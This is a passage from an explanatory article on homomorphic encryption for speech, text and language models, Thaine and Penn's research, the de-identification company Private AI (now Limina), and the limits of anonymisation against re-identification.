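Their method extracts features from encrypted speech but does not recognise it. In their experiments, the recogniser worked on the decrypted coefficients. In May 2019, Shi-Xiong Zhang, Yifan Gong and Dong Yu addressed the later recognition stage in *Encrypted Speech Recognition using Deep Polynomial Networks*. They built an acoustic model, the part of a recogniser that matches each frame with speech sounds, from polynomials so that a cloud server could run it on encrypted speech. The server sent back encrypted predictions, and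 the client's device helped turn them into words. This was slower and slightly less accurate than ordinary cloud recognition.

### Encrypted audio after 2019

Six years later, Nguyen, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Approximate Signal Processing (QASP)*, went from encrypted sound to an encrypted classification with no decryption in between. The researchers, from the Paris company Callyope, used Concrete, a compiler that also relies on lookup tables but uses a different encryption scheme. Concrete limits every intermediate value to 16 bits, or 65,536 possibilities, which is tight for a Fourier transform. In the worst case, a weighted sum of L samples, with N bits for each sample and M bits for each weight, needs

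⌈log₂(L × (2ᴺ − 1) × (2ᴹ − 1))⌉ bits

With 400 samples and four bits for each value, that comes to 17 bits, one too many. Using only every fourth sample reduces the total to 15. Nguyen and colleagues tried this and other shortcuts, including one that rounds the cosines and sines to 1, −1 or 0.

They then checked whether encrypted features led to the same statistical conclusions as ordinary ones, such as whether two groups of recordings differed significantly. On OxVoc, a collection of non-verbal sounds from people and animals, the standard transform changed 7 of 108 conclusions, and using every fourth sample changed 2. On VocalSet, ten hours of professional singing, the number of changed conclusions fell from 34 to 28 out of 576. They had compared eleven alternatives on the same data, so some of this gain may be due to chance.

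With the standard transform, their encrypted classifiers identified a singer's gender with 86 to 89 per cent accuracy, depending on the features, compared with 90 to 94 per cent on unencrypted audio. They were less accurate at telling four singing exercises apart, scoring 41 to 63 per cent, compared with 56 to 68 per cent on unencrypted audio and 39 per cent for always guessing the most common exercise. Cepstral coefficients were the most distorted features, but classifiers that used them lost only three or four percentage points of accuracy.

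In the version published at the Odyssey 2026 conference, Nguyen and colleagues describe their pipeline as the first fully secure one to compute such features directly from encrypted raw audio. Their 2025 version had credited Thaine and Penn with encrypting the coefficients, and appeared to group them with researchers who compute the features on the user's own device. That is hard to reconcile with the 2019 work, in which Thaine and Penn described extracting coefficients from an encrypted signal. Thaine's code also encrypts the samples before the Fourier transform. The encrypted classifier at the end of Nguyen and colleagues' pipeline has a better claim to novelty.

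They did not attempt speech recognition, and slowness alone would have made it impractical. On an Apple M2 chip, the Fourier transform of 64 milliseconds of encrypted sound took 12,970 seconds, more than three and a half hours. The same computation on unencrypted data took 0.004 seconds, about three million times faster.

Encrypted neural networks have become much faster on specialised hardware. In tests reported in *NPUFHE* (2026), a small image classifier took 810.7 seconds per encrypted image on an ordinary processor but 9.87 on an AI accelerator, and lost only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. Language models need more computation. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed about 366 seconds on one Nvidia H100 processor to run a prompt of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) through a model with eight billion parameters, and they still relied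 on polynomial approximations over a controlled range of inputs. Generating text adds further computation. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) needed 544 seconds for each new token from the much smaller GPT-2. On 30 November 2026 the Belgian company Belfort released Bel-0, an encrypted chatbot that produces two tokens per second from an eight-billion-parameter model, according to its chief executive's announcement, *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts*, reports that it runs on eight Nvidia B200 processors and is still about 70 times slower than a normal chatbot. On the demonstration page, Belfort tells users not to submit real sensitive data.

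## Encrypted text, de-identification and the founding of Private AI

Text needs less preparation for encryption than speech does, because letters are already separate symbols and no Fourier transform or logarithm is needed. In 2019 Thaine and Penn presented "Privacy-Preserving Character Language Modelling" at a symposium at Stanford University. According to the notes to the Datacast interview, the paper's method uses homomorphic encryption to calculate character bigram and trigram probabilities over sensitive data. These probabilities are the chances of seeing a character given the one or two characters before it, and they make up one of the simplest kinds of language model.

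The probability that *n* follows *a*, for example, is a ratio of two counts:

P(n | a) = count(an) / count(a)

A server can find both counts with addition and multiplication alone. In one general way of doing so, which may differ from Thaine and Penn's, the client sends an encrypted list for each letter of the alphabet, with a 1 wherever that letter occurs and a 0 everywhere else. For the text "banana bar", the server would work with these lists:

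| | b | a | n | a | n | a | space | b | a | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of *a* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Positions of *n* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *n* moved one place left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First row × third row | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row adds up to 2 and the first to 4. The client decrypts both totals and divides 2 by 4, which gives a probability of 0.5.

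Datacast's notes don't include run times, but the operations in this version are easy to count. With 26 letters and a space, there are 729 possible pairs and 19,683 possible triples, and each needs its own multiplication. No more than two multiplications are chained, so noise is hardly a problem. The computation is demanding because there are so many multiplications, and their number is multiplied again if the text is too long for one ciphertext. Encryption protects the text only during the counting, so if the finished probabilities are published, they may still reveal a rare sequence, such as part of a phone number.

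### Many numbers in one integer

Most language processing works with words instead of characters and represents each word by a word embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. GloVe, a widely used collection, has embeddings for 400,000 words, with 50 or 300 numbers each. In *The Chinese Remainder Theorem for Compact, Task-Precise, Efficient and Secure Word Embeddings*, Thaine and Penn (2021) packed each word's list into a single integer.

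The theorem in the title concerns remainders. Take two moduli with no common factor, such as 5 and 7. Every whole number from 0 to 34 leaves a different pair of remainders when divided by them, and all 35 possible pairs occur. The pair (3, 4) can therefore be packed into 18, the only number in that range that leaves 3 when divided by 5 and 4 when divided by 7. The pair (1, 2) becomes 16. Adding 18 and 16 gives 34, which unpacks to (4, 6), so one addition produces both sums. The same method works for 50 numbers with 50 moduli.

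Embeddings contain negative numbers and decimals, so Thaine and Penn convert them to positive integers. They choose how many decimal places to keep, multiply by the matching power of ten, and drop or round any remaining decimals. They then add a constant large enough to make every number positive, and choose moduli larger than any value in the list.

A sum can still reach its modulus and wrap around. The pair (4, 0) packs to 14 and (3, 0) to 28. Their sum, 42, should unpack to (7, 0) but gives (2, 0). Thaine and Penn propose recovering such sums by dividing by twice the modulus, but this does not work in general, because 42 divided by 10 also leaves a remainder of 2. Choosing moduli large enough for the biggest expected sum reliably avoids the problem. Doubling every modulus adds one bit per number, or about 50 bits for a 50-number embedding.

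They timed 100,000 operations on 50-number embeddings, using an ordinary laptop processor. The results, in milliseconds, were:

| Decimal places | Adding packed integers | Adding lists | Multiplying packed integers | Multiplying lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 57 | 37 | 57 |
| 2 | 18 | 57 | 54 | 57 |
| 3 | 18 | 57 | 72 | 60 |
| 4 | 18 | 58 | 102 | 57 |
| 5 | 27 | 57 | 131 | 57 |

The abstract gives the gain for addition as up to 48.27 per cent, but most of these timings show a larger gain, with packed addition taking about a third as long as unpacked. Packed multiplication is slower than unpacked at three or more decimal places. Thaine and Penn say that packing can still be worthwhile when a program does at least as many additions as multiplications. In their timings, an equal mix is faster packed up to three decimal places, but at four it takes 120 milliseconds packed and 115 unpacked.

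Packing also made the GloVe files up to 25.86 per cent smaller. That figure compares the packed file with one already cut to one decimal place; the packed file was 68.68 per cent smaller than the original. At three or more decimal places, packing the file with 50 numbers per word saved about 24 million bytes regardless of precision, or 1.2 bytes per number. Spaces and minus signs take up roughly that much in a text file, so most of the saving probably came from removing them. An ordinary zip program shrank the full-precision file to 69 million bytes, smaller than the packed file at two decimal places. But a zipped file has to be unzipped before its numbers can be used in arithmetic, whereas a program can add the packed integers directly or unpack only the words it needs.

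Thaine and Penn used two tasks to test whether so much rounding spoiled the results. In one, a program judged how closely a two-word phrase was related to another word or phrase. It added the embeddings of the words in a phrase, and they compared its scores with human ratings. Keeping one or two decimal places could match full precision. They also found that the average rounding error rose as the scores fell, which would let a developer choose a precision without running the whole task each time.

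The other task was to decide whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. With 50-number embeddings, a neural network was 76.9 per cent accurate at full precision and 77.3 per cent at one decimal place. With 300 numbers, accuracy fell from 79.4 to 79.0 per cent. Rounding to whole numbers lowered accuracy with the larger embeddings by about six percentage points, and rounding to tens made both sizes no better than guessing. The choice of embedding mattered more than the rounding. BERT, a 2018 Google model that adjusts each word's embedding to its context, was 8.9 points more accurate than the 50-number version on film reviews, but only 1.14 points more accurate on a second collection of opinions.

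None of these experiments used encryption, despite the word "secure" in the title. Thaine and Penn argue that the format would suit encrypted processing. Because many homomorphic schemes limit precision, a developer needs to know how much rounding a task can tolerate. They also suggest converting a user's words into embeddings on the phone before encrypting them, so that the server would not have to perform an encrypted lookup over all 400,000 entries.

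That argument is sound for rounding and for converting words on the phone, but weaker for packing. A packed 50-number embedding is an integer with more than a hundred digits, far too large for a plaintext modulus of 65,537. As Thaine and Penn note, homomorphic encryption libraries generally use the theorem in the opposite direction, to split large numbers into small ones. Packing also doesn't hide anything by itself, since anyone who knows the moduli can unpack the integer.

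Thaine and Penn also obtained a patent, US 11,461,551, "Secure word search", on 4 October 2022. A server could search for an encrypted word using the same subtraction as the activation-function lookup, where a match gives an encrypted zero, but the patent may claim something different. Patent Leaderboard lists the patent under a company called "Ai Incorporated", so it is unclear whether Private AI owns it.

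### A company built around removal

Thaine first tried to start a company in 2017, before any of her encryption papers appeared. She tested an early version of Private AI at the Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme at the University of Toronto's business school, and then scrapped the idea. She started again with Pieter Luitjens, an engineer she had met during her studies, and the University of Toronto dates the company's founding to 2019. Luitjens became chief technology officer. According to Private AI, he had worked on traffic-sign recognition for cars and specialised in running machine learning on devices with limited resources.

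Thaine started the company partly out of a concern for privacy that came from her work on acoustic forensics, but she also saw a commercial opportunity. In September 2020 she told Datacast that there was a "massive gap in the market" for privacy tools that people without a background in private machine learning could use. She said that laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation had set strict requirements and that the technology had not necessarily caught up.

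At that point she described two main uses. Organisations could pass sensitive datasets between their own teams, or filter the results of database queries so that less personal information circulated. She also mentioned building the software into apps and a browser extension. The product, called the GALATEA Anonymization Suite, anonymised data at the source and then encrypted it with methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The company later described its product mainly as a way to find and remove personal details.

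A Private AI brochure demonstrates de-identification on a sample insurance letter. The customer gives a policy number, says that a truck hit her parked car from behind at the Eaton Center on 13 March, and signs with her name and phone number. The company's program replaces each of these details with a numbered label such as [LOCATION_1] or [NAME_1]. The numbers can distinguish two people in the same document. Another version of the letter uses invented details instead of labels, and places the accident at the "Grand Inn" on 24 August. This version reads naturally, and a real detail that the program missed would be harder to pick out among the invented ones.

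Finding the details is the difficult part. Older tools searched for fixed patterns, such as a certain number of digits, and Thaine told the University of Toronto that the results could be bad. Private AI uses machine learning because whether "Jordan" is a customer, a country or a brand of shoe depends on the surrounding sentence.

The software runs on the customer's own computers, so Private AI never receives the data. Thaine had been drawn to homomorphic encryption because server operators can read the data they process, and the software addresses the same problem with far less computation. The customer removes the sensitive parts and can then send the rest to any ordinary program, which runs at normal speed. The commercial appeal is obvious given how slow encrypted computation was, although Thaine's published explanation for her change of mind gives a different reason.

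She gave it in June 2021, in Private AI's *Data Anonymization*, subtitled "Perspectives from a Former Skeptic". She wrote that when she began working on privacy, she "lived and breathed homomorphic encryption" and had a "tremendous mistrust of anonymization". Headlines about researchers who had identified people in supposedly anonymous data seemed to justify that mistrust. During her doctorate she looked into those cases and concluded that the data had never been properly anonymised. Her article with Penn, "Reasoning about unstructured data de-identification", had already appeared in the *Journal of Data Protection and Privacy* in 2020, according to her list of publications.

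People were the clearest link between the university and the company. Thaine says her classes and research there showed her where the technology had gaps, so the papers were a source of motivation and expertise. Neither the university's profile nor the company's account of its founders traces any product code to her papers on encryption or decipherment. Penn, who co-wrote nearly all of those papers, is not one of the two co-founders the company names.

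Thaine lists a $3.15 million seed round for Private AI in September 2021. The Business Development Bank of Canada led a larger round in November 2022, according to Thaine's biography for a technology conference. Microsoft's venture fund, M12, is also a backer. In May 2023 Private AI launched PrivateGPT, which limits the personal information that users share with OpenAI's ChatGPT.

The company now trades as Limina. The *Named Entity Recognition Demo* in its documentation, which is still on Private AI's website, uses the new name, and the University of Toronto's *Startup Job Board* lists Limina with the same description of its founders. When Niednagel became chief executive in August 2025, Graciano presented health data as the company's main focus and did not mention Thaine.

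A year later the company was still operating from Toronto and selling to industries well beyond health care. Limina's *What Japan's Enterprises Know About AI That North America Is About to Learn* (2026), a press release, claims eight large customers in Japan, including the bank MUFG and the telecoms group SoftBank. It also describes the software as "developed at the University of Toronto", whereas the university says only that the founders came from there.

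### Identifying people without their names

People can still be recognisable after their names are removed from a text. In the insurance letter, the labels hide who wrote it and where and when the accident happened, but not that a truck hit a parked car from behind. Someone with access to repair records or police reports might find a match. Details like this, which are harmless individually but can identify someone when combined, are called quasi-identifiers.

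Thaine's post describes the best-known case, in which the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the medical records of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, in hospital data without names. Only six voters in Cambridge shared his date of birth. Three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his postal code. The post conflates Sweeney's work on Weld, which she did in the 1990s, with a 2016 study of Texas hospital data.

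She replies that such datasets "were never truly anonymous in the first place", because whoever released them had removed the names but left the quasi-identifiers. Privacy researchers have since developed ways to deal with quasi-identifiers, such as k-anonymity, which requires every person in a dataset to share theirs with at least k − 1 others. If k is 10, a birth date, sex and postal code can never narrow the search to fewer than ten records. The publisher does this by making the details less specific, for example by giving a year of birth instead of a full date.

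This reply would be circular if it counted every dataset in which someone is identified as badly anonymised, because no failure could then count against anonymisation. Thaine avoids this by relying on a systematic review by Khaled El Emam and colleagues, who judged attacks on health data against existing standards. She reports that they found only one successful attack on properly anonymised data, which identified 2 people out of 15,000. That is about 0.013 per cent, below the 0.04 per cent that she gives as the acceptable risk under the "Safe Harbor" provision of US health privacy law. The provision lists the types of identifier that an organisation must remove, but sets no such figure.

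This is decent evidence about tables of health records, but one attack is weak support for a general conclusion, and the result applies poorly to free text. A publisher can count how many people share each combination of values in a table because the columns are fixed, but a letter or a doctor's note can mention anything, including a rare job, a family quarrel or an unusual injury, and nobody can list in advance which details to count. Removing all such details would also take out much of what makes the text useful. For example, an insurer needs to know about the truck to assess the claim in the sample letter.

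The review also dates from 2011, before language models could do this kind of matching. Sweeney had to obtain a voter list and work out which columns to compare. A language model can read unstructured text, guess the writer's age, occupation or home town from passing remarks, and check those guesses against other documents. This makes an attack easier, and it relies on the details that remain after names and numbers are removed.

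Lawyers have begun to doubt anonymisation as a legal defence for this reason. Bloomberg Law's *AI Identification Means Anonymization Isn't a Safe Legal Harbor* warns that regulators may decide that people in supposedly anonymous data remain reasonably identifiable. Companies could then face stricter rules on consent and disclosure, and might need to add differential privacy or formal audits of re-identification risk. The article predicts legal risk but does not establish how often a language model could identify people in text that a good program had cleaned.

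Limina's own sector accepts that names are only part of the problem. In April, HLTH (2026), a health-industry events and media company, published a podcast episode that discussed the firm's work. The episode's summary lists age ranges, locations and diagnoses as sources of risk, and repeats the target of 0.04 per cent. It also mentions the risk that a model will memorise real patient information. De-identifying the training data reduces that risk, and according to the summary, Providence Health, a US hospital group, has used Limina to do this when training chatbots.

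How much de-identification helps depends partly on how many personal details the program finds. Limina claims to detect more than 99.5 per cent, against 60 to 70 per cent for general-purpose tools from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These are the company's own figures, from a press release that does not describe the test. Even at 99.5 per cent, if the misses are independent, about 95,000 of every million documents with 20 personal details each would keep at least one, though many of the remaining details would identify nobody.

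A customer also has to decide what to protect. Schneider, Bailie and Iacobucci (2025), in *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off*, argue that companies want a simple way to comply with the law but find that anonymisation requires difficult choices, including which units to protect and how far the protection should extend. In the insurer's case, the unit could be one letter or one person. Ten letters from the same person may each be safe alone but together describe a car, a commute, an illness and a divorce. Even an accurate program would miss that if it cleaned one letter at a time.
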